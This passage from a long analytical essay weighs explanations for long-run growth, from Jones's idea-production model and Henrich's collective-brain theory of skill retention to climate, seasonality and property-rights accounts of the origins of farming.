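The simulation had too many people in it, however, so Jones worked backwards. For each period, he solved for the π that would reproduce actual population growth. Where even a π of zero gave too many people, he added a temporary fall in productivity, of the kind that war or plague might cause. On this reckoning, the world found about 110,000 times as many ideas per year in the twentieth century as it did between 25,000 and 10,000 BC:

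| Source of the increase | Factor |
|---|---|
| Larger population | 108 |
| Help from earlier ideas | 4 |
| Larger share of output paid to inventors | 245 |

Jones's method cannot show that paying inventors was the most important single factor in the transition to modern growth, as he concludes. Nobody knows what inventors earned in 4000 BC, and Jones chose π to make the model fit the population figures. Because π multiplies the number of people, just as q and c do, it would also include the effects of literacy, better food or the printing press. The factor of 245 is better understood as the contribution of everything except population and earlier ideas.

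Jones's estimates also put the big improvement in institutions well after the Industrial Revolution had begun. His estimate of π is about 0.9 percent for the eighteenth century and 0.4 percent for the nineteenth, slightly lower than for the fourth millennium BC. It then rises to 5 percent in the twentieth century, a value he chose to fix the scale. When he keeps π at its nineteenth-century level instead, the takeoff arrives more than 300 years late. These figures are for the whole world, so they could easily hide a change in Britain.

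Jones also has to assume that ideas were easier to find than they seem to be now. He settled on a φ of 0.5, because higher values implied that people around 5000 BC devoted as much as 5 percent of output to invention. In his model, technology can outpace population growth only if λ/(1 − φ) is above land's share of output, which is one third. The estimate for the modern American economy is about 0.29. If ideas had always been that hard to find, the model's population would have kept growing without an industrial revolution. So either ideas were easier to find in the past, or ability or coordination was rising at the same time.

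### Growth that makes people abler

In the models so far, people become better educated only by learning on the job or by saving and investing. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997, final version 2000), Galor and Weil let parents choose whether to spend their limited time raising more children or educating fewer. Galor and Weil assume that technology improves faster when the population is larger or better educated, and that schooling is worth more when technology is changing.

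The last idea comes from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn everything they need by watching their parents if farming methods stay the same for generations. But when methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date, and children benefit from being able to judge new methods for themselves.

Galor and Weil show that, under these assumptions, parents don't pay for any schooling until technology is improving fast enough to make it worthwhile. In a small population, technology never improves that fast. But even unschooled people improve technology a little, which lets the population grow, and a larger population improves technology faster. Eventually progress is fast enough that parents begin to educate their children. Educated children improve technology faster still, which makes schooling more valuable. Thousands of years of gradual change can therefore end in a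 rapid acceleration with no outside shock.

For medium-sized populations, the model has two stable outcomes, slow progress without schooling and fast progress with it. A society of that size could stay poor while an equally large one grew richer, and a big enough temporary boost to schooling could move the poor society from slow to fast progress.

The model also explains how incomes escaped the Malthusian trap. At first, better technology lets parents afford more children, so population growth rises with incomes. In western Europe, population growth absorbed about two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820. Later, technology changes so quickly that parents prefer fewer, better-educated children. Annual births in England fell from about 154 per 1,000 women of childbearing age in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

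People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 averaged 2.3 years of schooling. The average rose to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 years for those born in 1897–1906. Most of the increase came after industrialisation was under way, which suggests that mass schooling did more to sustain growth than to start it. Schooling has the same role in the model, where a growing population sets off the change.

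This model treats everyone in a generation as identical, so it can't represent a small group of exceptional engineers who matter more than the average worker. It also holds inherited ability constant, although Oded Galor and Omer Moav later built a model in which natural selection changes it.

Galor and Weil have no separate term for organisation, but their population term includes some of its effect. They expect a larger population to speed up technological progress because it supplies more ideas, creates more demand for them and spreads them faster. Demand and the spread of ideas depend on trade and contact as well as on population size.

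## Did early humans pull ahead through better brains or through shared knowledge?

Ability and organisation have the same effect in a growth formula, so telling them apart requires direct evidence about people and how they lived. The oldest evidence comes from before farming, when humans moved out of Africa into rainforest, desert and tundra. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) dates the start of that expansion to about 60,000 years ago. By about 12,000 years ago people lived in most of the world's major ecosystems, while chimpanzees still live only in tropical Africa.

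### The case for brains

Human brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years and are now about 3.5 times as large as a chimpanzee's. Brain tissue takes a long time to develop and uses a lot of energy, so an animal with a bigger brain must find more food or save energy elsewhere. Natural selection is therefore unlikely to have kept enlarging the brain unless this brought some benefit. Comparisons across species suggest that the benefit was greater cognitive ability, which tends to increase with brain size.

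Brain size cannot explain anything that happened in the last 300,000 years, but brain shape kept changing until at least 100,000 and perhaps 35,000 years ago. The archaeologist Richard Klein has proposed that a late genetic change caused modern behaviour. This is a loose term for the ritual objects, musical instruments and more elaborate tools that archaeologists associate with the Later Stone Age, which began in Africa roughly 50,000 years ago, and with the Upper Palaeolithic, its counterpart in Europe.

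The case for better brains needs a change in individuals at about the right time, and a late genetic change would fit. But this idea is hard to test because skulls don't preserve the brain's wiring. If the main evidence for the genetic change is the new behaviour it is meant to explain, that evidence isn't independent.

### The case for shared knowledge

European explorers stranded in Australia, the Amazon or the Arctic repeatedly froze, starved or poisoned themselves. Henrich writes in *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation* that a local adolescent could easily have survived in these places. The explorers and the locals had the same kind of brain, but the locals had also inherited generations of knowledge about how to live there. Even making fire is hard to work out alone, and some isolated foraging groups have lost the skill. These cases show that intelligence alone is often not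 enough to survive, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is enough, because disasters probably become famous more often than quiet successes do.

Muthukrishna and Henrich call a connected population a collective brain, with people as its neurons. They argue that an innovation doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. New techniques mostly come from lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of old ideas, and people can use them without understanding why they work.

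Henrich illustrates the value of contact with a simple model. Each person has some chance of inventing a useful trick, and those who don't invent it may learn it by watching others who know it. Suppose 5 percent of people in one population invent the trick and each person watches two others, while in a second population only 0.5 percent invent it but each person watches ten others. If the chance of learning the trick from someone who knows it is 30 percent, the share of people who know it eventually settles at about 11 percent in the first population and 97 percent in the second.

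The result depends on whether each person who knows the trick passes it on to more than one other person on average. The average is 0.6 in the first population and 3 in the second. The model also gives everybody some chance of inventing the trick, which Yudkowsky doubts for hard problems. The 30 percent chance of learning the trick depends partly on the learner's brain.

In a study Henrich describes, a demonstrator performed a task with some movements that looked unnecessary. Most chimpanzees dropped those movements, while children copied them. Faithful copying preserves techniques that nobody fully understands, because a learner who drops every step that seems pointless will sometimes drop one that matters. Humans seem to have evolved an unusual talent for this kind of copying, so the best evidence for the role of shared knowledge is also evidence that human brains differ from those of other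 apes.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) calculates how large a population must be to retain a difficult skill. Suppose N people practise a craft such as net-making, and everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best of them. The average skill then changes for two reasons.

The first is that learners choose a skilled person to copy. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually skilled people. The best of N people is then on average β × ln N above the mean, where β measures the curve's spread and ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which rises by about 0.7 whenever N doubles.

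Against this, copying is imperfect. A typical learner ends up worse than the model by an amount α, although a few do better through luck or experiment. Those lucky few raise the average result by 0.577 × β, so the average learner falls short by α − 0.577β. Adding the gain and the loss gives the change in average skill per generation:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The skill holds steady when Δz is zero, which happens at a population of

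N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to pass on. A skill with a ratio of 7 needs about 616 learners, and one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies the required number by 2.7. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β, for a large and a small population.

| | 5,000 learners | 1,000 learners |
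|---|---|---|
| Easier skill (α/β = 7) | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| Harder skill (α/β = 9) | +0.1 | −1.5 |

A population that shrinks from 5,000 to 1,000 therefore keeps improving at the easier skill while it gradually loses the harder one. The loss stops only when people fall back on something simple enough for 1,000 learners to maintain. More variation in people's mistakes helps, because some mistakes are improvements, and the next generation copies those.

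N is the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be much larger or smaller than a village or tribe. Two groups of 2,500 learners in isolated valleys would both lose the harder skill, but coordination through regular contact would be enough for the same 5,000 people to keep it.

Better brains can also help a group keep a skill, because α depends partly on how well people learn. If an improvement in learning cut the ratio from 9 to 7, about 616 people could keep a skill that used to need 4,550. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, so his model can't be used to test whether brains mattered, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim about chimpanzees. If a skill had an illustrative ratio of 25 for chimpanzees, they would need about 40 billion learners to keep it.

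### Do people really copy the best?

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues object that the result depends on unrealistic assumptions about how people learn. In their simulations, population size has no effect on skill if children learn only from a parent or if everyone copies the most common behaviour. Several studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents are the main teachers. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a decline in skill would make people abandon a technique. A fishing community whose catch with nets fell from 100 fish a day to 90 might practise more, trade with its neighbours or just eat less fish.

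*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that people learn in two stages: first from their parents, then from experts when the experts are clearly better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people say they learned most skills from a parent, but young men learn elephant hunting from great hunters. The Aka also recently took up the crossbow, which they could not have done if everyone had learned only from parents. The paper also argues that losing part of a skill can make the rest useless, since someone who forgets how to make a bowstring is left with a bow that doesn't work at all rather than one that is 10 percent worse.

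Henrich's original paper already allowed for learning from parents. It found that if people copy the best only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the required population stays the same. This holds only if children who copy their parents lose no skill on average, which is an odd assumption in a model built on imperfect copying. If copying a parent lost as much skill as copying an expert, half of all learning came from parents, and the variation in skill stayed the same, a skill with a ratio of 7 would need about 380,000 learners instead of 616. Larger populations would still sustain harder skills, but Henrich's numbers shouldn't be taken literally.

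*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) notes that the effect of population also depends on the shape of the skill curve. With an ordinary bell curve, the best of 5,000 people is only slightly further above average than the best of 1,000, and the effect of population is about a third as large as in Henrich's version, which uses a Gumbel curve. Data from Tonga give some support for his choice. Women there were learning a lost weaving technique that people had begun to reconstruct from a museum specimen. Their skills followed a Gumbel curve, and the estimates of α and β made losses plausible if instructors weren't skilled enough.

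### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmania, one of the cases in Kremer's test of population size, is also Henrich's main example. People walked there about 34,000 years ago, long before the sea cut it off. There were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them were learners, after leaving out children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise a given craft. That is enough, by his formula, for skills with a ratio of up to about 7.4.

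The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the Australian mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished. Stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, gradually improved.

A cold, wet climate doesn't explain the difference. The foragers of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but harsher climate, and they had bows, fishing nets, sewn clothing and proper canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of the Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

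Vaesen and colleagues reply that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians kept weaving baskets, mining ochre and building waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. They also made bark canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy but Henrich describes as crude rafts that women often had to swim beside and pull.

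This is a serious objection, because Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first. He suggests that people used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing, so that the skill they lost was tailoring, and Henrich and colleagues likewise want to judge the tools as part of a whole package. That is possible, but no clothes have survived that could confirm it. Even the evidence that Tasmanians gave up fishing is in doubt, since the old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Much of Henrich's case therefore rests on tools that the mainlanders had and the Tasmanians may never have made. Isolation would also explain that gap, because new inventions couldn't cross the water.

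### Islands and toolkits

Disputes over a single site matter less when the evidence comes from many societies. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing equipment in 10 Pacific island societies around the time of European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and scored each by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Islands with more people, such as Hawaii with 275,000, had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

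They chose islands because the sea limits contact, so an island's population roughly matches the number of people who can learn from each other. But ten cases is a very small sample, and *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) disputes that the Pacific data support Henrich's model at all.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. But Collard's other studies mostly found no effect among hunter-gatherers, who live much more like early humans did. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival factor, such as the risk of a food shortage, and only two of them supported an effect of population size.

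Henrich and colleagues think that count is unfair, because several of the six negative studies share much the same data and one doesn't test the idea at all. They also think the studies measured the wrong thing. One treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although Shoshone groups intermarried and held yearly rituals together. Many of the region's peoples even used common shell currencies. The headcounts were doubtful as well:

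| Group | Estimate used in the negative studies | Alternative estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yurok | 2,500 | 3,100 |
| Wappo | 1,170 | 4,600 |
| North Foothills Yokuts | 360 | 3,900 |
| Mono Lake Paiute | 170 | 7,032 |

Errors this large could easily hide a real effect. The forager studies are therefore weak evidence against Henrich's model and no evidence for it. To test it on foragers, researchers would have to measure who learned from whom before looking at the tools. Otherwise the model's defenders can explain away any negative result by saying that the groups were in contact.

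The positive studies are also flawed, because neither Kline and Boyd nor Collard and colleagues accounted for specialisation. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master harder techniques than someone who also has to farm. If specialisation explains their results, Henrich's account of copying loses support, but the broader case for coordination doesn't, since specialisation is a form of coordination.

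The importance of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. Henrich's model treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) instead uses the economist Herbert Simon's definition, which is based on how much a thing's parts depend on one another. Population size mattered much less under that definition.

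### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can control who learns from whom. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues showed groups of volunteers how to make a simple tool with a low reward and a complex tool with a high one. Volunteers could see how well others in their group were doing and choose whom to copy. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to settle for the simple tool and permanently lose the complex one. Henrich and colleagues, including Derex, write in their reply that larger groups also developed better techniques in experiments with knots and jigsaw puzzles.

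Larger groups don't always do better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), volunteers made paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Those who saw more planes had access to better designs, yet flight distances improved over the generations only when each person saw one predecessor's plane. People practising alone improved about as much. Volunteers who saw several planes may have had too much to keep in mind, and so struggled to pick out what was worth copying.

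If that explanation is right, the value of a large group depends on how well its members remember. Paper planes are also easy to improve by trial and error, so making them may not be the kind of skill for which Henrich expects group size to matter most. Together, the experiments show that a larger group can preserve difficult techniques, but only if its members can identify the good ones and learn them.

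### When did modern behaviour begin?

If shared knowledge explains modern behaviour, populations should have grown or become better connected shortly before that behaviour appeared. Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas tried to show this in 2009 with a variant of Henrich's model. They used genetic data to estimate when each part of the world reached the population density that Europe had at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, then compared those dates with when modern behaviour appeared in each place.

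Vaesen and colleagues found mismatches between population and behaviour in sub-Saharan Africa, Australia and much of Asia. Newer genetic estimates suggest that modern behaviour appeared in Africa between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, while the population was shrinking, and in Europe when the population was at a historic low. Klein and colleagues looked for a link between population and behaviour in the South African record and found none. These findings count against the idea that population growth was the trigger. They are weaker evidence about contact between groups, which genetic estimates of population size don't measure directly.

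The dates also count against a genetic change around 50,000 years ago. Henrich mentions barbed bone points from Africa that are about 89,000 years old, so people were making some elaborate tools long before the Later Stone Age. Such finds are sporadic, as we would expect if small groups kept inventing techniques and losing them, although a defender of the genetic proposal could argue that the gaps show only the later change lasted. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours but simpler technology, and Henrich speculates that this was because their groups were smaller and less sociable.

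Neither side can identify a clear trigger, and there may not have been one. Brain shape changed over as much as 65,000 years, and the new tools appeared at different times in different regions. That looks more like a slow process with local setbacks than a single event.

### Brains and knowledge evolved together

Muthukrishna and Henrich propose that large brains evolved mainly to acquire and store useful knowledge. In their simulation, a larger brain can hold more knowledge, and knowledge helps an animal find the extra food that a larger brain needs. Better-fed groups grow, which gives each learner more individuals to learn from. When there is more to learn, a longer childhood and skill at choosing good teachers become worthwhile, and each of these changes makes the others more valuable.

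Cooking is the clearest example of how the human body came to rely on knowledge that exists only because people teach and copy one another. It gets more calories out of the same food, which helps to fuel a large brain. Yet nobody is born knowing how to cook, and people can lose the ability to make fire.

In most versions of the simulation, this process stalls. It takes off only under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying, contact with many others, and ancestors who were already good at learning for themselves. The last condition makes individual ability essential, because copying is useless until somebody has discovered something worth copying.

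Since Muthukrishna and Henrich built these links into the simulation, it shows only that the feedback could have happened, not that it did. Comparisons between species fit it reasonably well. Among animals that learn from each other, those with larger brains tend to live in larger groups and have longer childhoods. Dunbar's hypothesis that animals need larger brains to keep track of more allies also predicts the link between brain size and group size, and both explanations could be right.

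Brains and knowledge both mattered, but their relative importance depends on the comparison. Humans and chimpanzees differ greatly in their brains, and no amount of contact with humans has made up for that. Stranded explorers differed from the local people almost entirely in what they knew. After human brains reached their modern form, shared knowledge could still grow, far faster than genes could change.

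## Did farming begin because people found new ways to organise?

People with modern brains lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years. Then, between about 11,500 and 5,000 years ago, groups with no contact between them began growing crops on several continents. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, list the earliest domesticated plants in each region:

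| Region | First crops | Years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Wheat, barley | 11,500 |
| Northern Peru | Arrowroot | 10,000 |
| Mexico | Squash | 9,000 |
| China | Millet, rice | 8,000 |
| Highland New Guinea | Yam, banana, taro | More than 7,000 |
| West Africa | Sorghum | 5,000 |
| South India | Millet | 5,000 |
| Eastern United States | Squash, sunflower | 5,000 |

Archaeologists think most of these were separate inventions, because each region started with its own wild plants and crops from elsewhere appear only later. Counts of independent origins range from seven to about a dozen.

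A single jump in intelligence can't easily explain this pattern. Rising seas had already separated the Americas from Asia, so a new gene in southwest Asia could not have reached Peru. A gene from before the separation could have been in both places, but then people would have carried it for a long time without farming. Similar genetic changes could have arisen separately in each region, but that coincidence would need explaining. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) write that they know of no proposal that people's capacity for culture changed in a major way at this time.

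Ignorance doesn't explain the delay either. The archaeologist Kent Flannery knew of no human group that failed to understand that plants grow from seeds.

But better organisation also has trouble explaining the pattern, unless something prompted people on several continents to reorganise within a few thousand years of each other. The obvious candidate is the end of the last ice age.

### A steadier climate

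Richerson and his colleagues argue that nobody could have farmed during the ice age. The climate was dry, and the air held about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 250, which slowed plant growth. Temperatures also swung sharply, sometimes within decades. Sediments off California show swings of about 8°C in sea temperature between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C since the ice age ended.

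Foragers can cope with a bad year for one plant by eating another, but farmers who depend on barley have fewer options. Even today, bad weather destroys perhaps a tenth of a typical country's crops. Richerson and colleagues suggest that during the ice age, the kind of disaster we now expect once a century might have come once a decade. Even in the fastest known case, people took about 4,000 years to go from ordinary foraging to farming villages, and the ice-age climate kept changing before anyone could get that far.

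The climate became more stable about 11,600 years ago. After that, in their view, farming was bound to replace foraging eventually almost everywhere it was possible. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so their numbers grow and they displace or absorb their neighbours.

Richerson and colleagues argue that food shortages caused by population growth, an older explanation for farming, can't explain why it began when it did, because they would have occurred much earlier. A population that starts at 1 percent of what the land can feed and can grow by up to 1 percent a year reaches 99 percent of the limit in about 920 years. Modern humans had at least 30,000 years, so shortages were probably common throughout the ice age.

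There was also a warm period about 130,000 years ago, but nobody farmed then. Richerson and colleagues think people at that time probably lacked the mental or cultural capacity, although the climate may also have been less stable than today's. So individual capacity may well have been necessary for farming, but people had it long before they began to farm.

A steady climate made farming possible, but it doesn't explain why people in southwest Asia started more than 6,000 years before people in eastern North America, or why Californians and Australians were still foraging when Europeans arrived.

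### Storing food for the hungry season

In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, the economist Andrea Matranga (2024) attributes some of these differences to how much the seasons varied. Slow changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit made sunlight in the northern hemisphere more seasonal 12,000 years ago than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. Where food was plentiful for part of the year but scarce in the winter or dry season, people could do better by settling down and storing it. Once they lived beside their stores, they had to change much less to start farming.

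His model can be illustrated with a band that lives on a hill and can move to a valley every December. In a mild climate, the hill provides 1.3 units of food in July and 0.7 in December, while the valley provides 1.0 in December. The band does best by moving, which gives it 1.3 and then 1.0. In a more seasonal climate, the hill provides 1.8 in July and 0.2 in December, while the valley provides 0.5 in December. A band that moves gets 1.8 and then 0.5. A band that stays on the hill and stores food can eat 1.0 in both months. Staying provides less food in total (2.0 instead of 2.3), but the band avoids going hungry in December, so in the model it prefers to settle.

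To test this, Matranga used a computer reconstruction of the world's climate over the past 22,000 years. He divided the land into 1,024 squares and the time into periods of 500 years, then added the dates of seven independent inventions of farming and the dates when 160 countries adopted it. In his preferred estimate, places with an extra 8°C between summer and winter took up farming about 1,500 years earlier, although his introduction gives the figure as 1,000. The estimated odds of inventing farming also rise steeply with seasonality:

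| Difference between summer and winter | Odds of inventing farming in a 500-year period |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12°C (average) | 1 in 2,600 |
| 20°C | 1 in 700 |
| 33°C (highest) | 1 in 77 |

These odds rest on only seven inventions, so they are very rough. The evidence from adoption dates is also less clear-cut than the headline estimate suggests. When Matranga compares only places in the same part of the world, the effect of temperature largely disappears and the effect of seasonal rainfall becomes stronger. Finer data on 750 archaeological sites in Europe and western Asia support his argument, but for those sites he had to use twentieth-century climate as a proxy for ancient climate.

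The archaeology mostly fits his sequence. In the Middle East, northern China and the Sahel, people settled and stored food before they farmed, but in Mexico some farming came first.

The two climate explanations are compatible. People can store enough food for a winter they know is coming, but not for several bad decades in a row. Storage would therefore have been most useful in a climate that was predictable from year to year but harsh for part of each year. Even then, storing food was only worthwhile if neighbours didn't take it.

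### Who gets to eat the harvest?

Bowles and Choi argue that farming needed a new institution, private property in crops, animals and stores. They start from evidence that early farming was hard work for little food. In their comparison, 15 crops grown without animal-drawn ploughs yielded only 63 percent as many calories per hour of work as the food supply of five foraging groups.

Those figures come mostly from the twentieth century, and five foraging groups is a small sample. However, modern foragers live mostly on land that farmers didn't want, so foragers in richer places may have done even better. Cemetery data also suggest that the population of the Levant had been stable or falling for almost 800 years before farming began there. With so much land per person, people had little reason to choose a method that used less land but took more work.

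Foragers' sharing customs made farming even less attractive. Mobile foragers usually share large catches with the whole group. Among the !Kung of Botswana and the Batek of Malaysia, when people tried farming, others claimed a share of their crops and animals. Someone who clears a field, saves seed and waits months for a harvest bears the whole burden but keeps only part of the food.

Bowles and Choi model this as a game between pairs of people. Some players share equally and punish anyone who refuses. Others keep what they produce, fight to defend it, and sometimes dispute what someone else has. Disputes are less common over farmed food because it is easier to tell who owns a fenced goat than a wild one.

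To illustrate the model, suppose that losing a fight is as bad as losing 200 units of food, and that people who claim their own food will dispute a forager's catch half the time and a farmer's harvest a fifth of the time.

| | Forager | Farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Food produced | 100 | 120 |
| Cost of seed | 0 | 30 |
| Left from own food if everyone shares | 50 | 30 |
| Left from own food if everyone claims their own, after disputes | 25 | 58 |

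People do better by foraging if everyone shares food, and by farming if everyone claims their own. Farming is better in the second case because farmers lose less to disputes, even though it produces less food after subtracting seed. But people gain nothing by claiming their own food when most others still share and punish those who don't. With these numbers, farming becomes the better choice once about 38 percent of the group claim their own food, but foragers benefit from claiming their own food only once about 88 percent of them do so. The group will therefore keep sharing unless many people change at once.

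In the model, people usually choose whatever would benefit them most given how others behaved last time, but occasionally someone does something else. Very rarely, enough people do this at once to switch the group to private property. If too few do, some may start farming, but the group returns to its old sharing rules and they give it up.

Bowles and Choi think the steadier climate made such a change more likely by letting some foragers settle down. A house or a store of nuts has a more obvious owner than a wandering herd. If settling meant that foragers' possessions were disputed a fifth of the time instead of half, the share needed in the example would fall from 88 to 80 percent. Farming could then follow, and it would make property easier to defend.

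Their earlier paper, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene* (2013), used an agent-based simulation, which models many individuals interacting. In the simulation, farming took off once it and property rights had spread together. The Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, summarised the paper as concluding that neither farming nor property alone drove the other. Bowles described the idea as an informed theory, according to KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013).

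The theory does explain some things that a gradual rise in farming's productivity would not. Among 870 small-scale societies that ethnographers studied, mostly in the mid-twentieth century, about 23 percent got at most 15 percent of their food from farming, another 23 percent got at least 85 percent, and only about 21 percent were near the middle. If productivity were all that mattered, most groups should have mixed farming with foraging as conditions allowed. Rulers also don't seem to have forced people to farm, because the first states appeared at least 1,800 years after the first crops in every region where Bowles and Choi could date both.

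The model is hard to refute, though, because it makes the switch to farming a rare accident. Bowles and Choi say Australia had good farmland and neighbours who farmed, but lacked the right property rights. Matranga explains the lack of farming there by climate, since seasonality increased sharply only in the northern hemisphere. Richerson and colleagues would expect Australians to have taken up farming eventually. Australia fits all three explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

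### Learning to live in one place

In a 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson offers a simpler explanation, that people slowly learned more about managing plants and animals until they "finally knew enough" to live off the plants near one place. He dismisses the idea that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. In 2022 he put more weight on networks of trade and travel between settled populations.

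Gradual learning can explain the long delays between first crops and full farming, but on its own it doesn't easily explain why farming began when it did. Richerson and colleagues point out that people made no visible progress towards farming in 30,000 years of the ice age, yet needed only about 4,000 years afterwards in the fastest case. Hanson's explanation works much better if the unstable ice-age climate kept making what people had learned useless. It then requires no new institution at the start, only the sharing of techniques that foragers already practised.

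### Did growth speed up when people began farming?

In describing a farming mode, Hanson assumes that growth accelerated with farming. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, found no such acceleration. They used 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado to estimate population growth, because more people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable remains. After correcting for the loss of older material, they estimated that the forager population there grew by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. The populations of European societies that were farming or adopting farming grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly every 1,700 years.

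A forager growth rate of 0.04 percent would make it hard to attribute the jump in growth to farming. Hanson's estimate for the farming era, 0.076 percent, is less than twice that rate, while his estimate for foragers is more than a hundred times lower. If foragers were already growing at 0.04 percent, most of the increase must have come from something they shared with farmers. Zahid and colleagues suggest the global climate or human biology.

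Inferring population from radiocarbon dates has its own difficulties, which *Culture Process and the Interpretation of Radiocarbon Data* and other papers discuss. Farmers and foragers may leave different amounts of datable material per person, and archaeologists don't dig everywhere equally. But these problems would more easily distort a comparison of population sizes than a growth rate over thousands of years, unless the bias changed over time. It could well have changed as people took up farming.

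Evidence from cemeteries seems to show the opposite. The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and his colleagues found that the ages of the dead changed around the start of farming in a way that implies more births, perhaps two more per woman. Settled mothers don't have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they can have children closer together. But cemetery data can't show how much death rates changed.

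Zahid and colleagues calculate that, with death rates like those of modern foragers, women need about 4.11 births each to sustain growth of 0.04 percent a year. Another 0.04 births per woman would double the growth rate. Two more births per woman, with no increase in deaths and 25 years to a generation, would raise it to about 1.6 percent and double the population about every 45 years. Growth that fast never lasted long, so either most of the extra children must have died before having children of their own, or the rise in births must have been brief. The birth evidence and the radiocarbon evidence can therefore both be right if populations went through short booms and busts around a slow long-run trend.

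Farming clearly let far more people live on the same land, but that doesn't show that the growth rate rose permanently. Bowles and Choi cite an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early Europe could supply over two-thirds of the calories for a family of five. Foragers used about 6,000 hectares (60 square kilometres) per family.

### More people in worse health

Skeletons suggest that the first farmers were worse off than the foragers before them. The farmers were generally shorter, with more worn teeth and more signs of joint disease and infection. But in the Natufian culture of the Middle East, people became shorter when they settled and began storing food, before cereals became their main food, so farming can't be the whole reason for the decline.

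Matranga thinks people accepted less food in return for a steadier supply. When a starving child starts to eat again, the spurt of growth leaves a mark in the bone called a Harris line. In the central Ohio Valley, foragers averaged 165 cm in height and 11 Harris lines. The first farmers there were about 3 cm shorter but averaged only four lines. The lines became much rarer after farming began in five of the seven places with figures from both periods.

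Height depends on illness as well as food, and people who live close to each other and to animals catch more diseases. But both poor food and illness make individuals less capable. On this evidence, people built the farming economy while their average physical condition was getting worse, although fewer childhood famines may have partly made up for it. The extra output supported a larger population, as it usually does in a Malthusian economy.

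In Bowles and Choi's game, farmers can also end up worse off than the foragers they replace. Whenever farming is less productive than foraging, a population of property-owning farmers has less food per person than one of foragers who share. So a new institution can spread without making anyone better at producing food or better fed.

### Which steps needed new rules?

Planting a few crops probably didn't require any new institutions. People in Mexico grew squash for about 4,000 years before they began domesticating maize and beans, and for much of that time they kept moving and foraging. A patch of squash takes little work, so its owner loses little if others take some of the crop.

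Settling down wasn't enough by itself to start farming either. The Jomon people of Japan lived in villages 11,000 years ago and made huge amounts of pottery, but the first clear signs of domesticated plants there date from about 3,000 years ago. They had little reason to plant crops because they could gather acorns and other wild food nearby and store the acorns securely.

New rules mattered most once people depended on the harvest, because they then had to save seed through the hungry months and keep breeding animals alive. That is difficult if any neighbour can demand food. Archaeologists have found private stores and family plots at early farming sites, and signs that some settled foragers already owned houses and stores. These finds fit Bowles and Choi's sequence, but a storage pit inside a house doesn't show whether the neighbours had a right to its contents.

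Full private property may not have been necessary for farming. The Huron of North America farmed and hunted, and Richerson and colleagues note that they seem to have kept relying on sharing to cope with bad harvests instead of spreading out their fields. The Huron suffered frequent and catastrophic food shortages, so farming under the old sharing rules was possible but risky. Some agreement about who could eat the seed corn was probably essential, whether the owner was a person, a family or a whole village. Such rules would have mattered even more for herds and fruit trees, which take years of care before they yield much.

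## Why did writing, states and empires not start lasting growth?

By 3000 BC, people in Mesopotamia and Egypt had writing, tax records and kings. Law codes, coins, paid officials and empires of tens of millions of people followed over the next 3,000 years. Few changes have done more to help strangers work together, so if better coordination drives growth, these should have sped it up. But Hanson concedes that writing had no visible effect on the growth rate.

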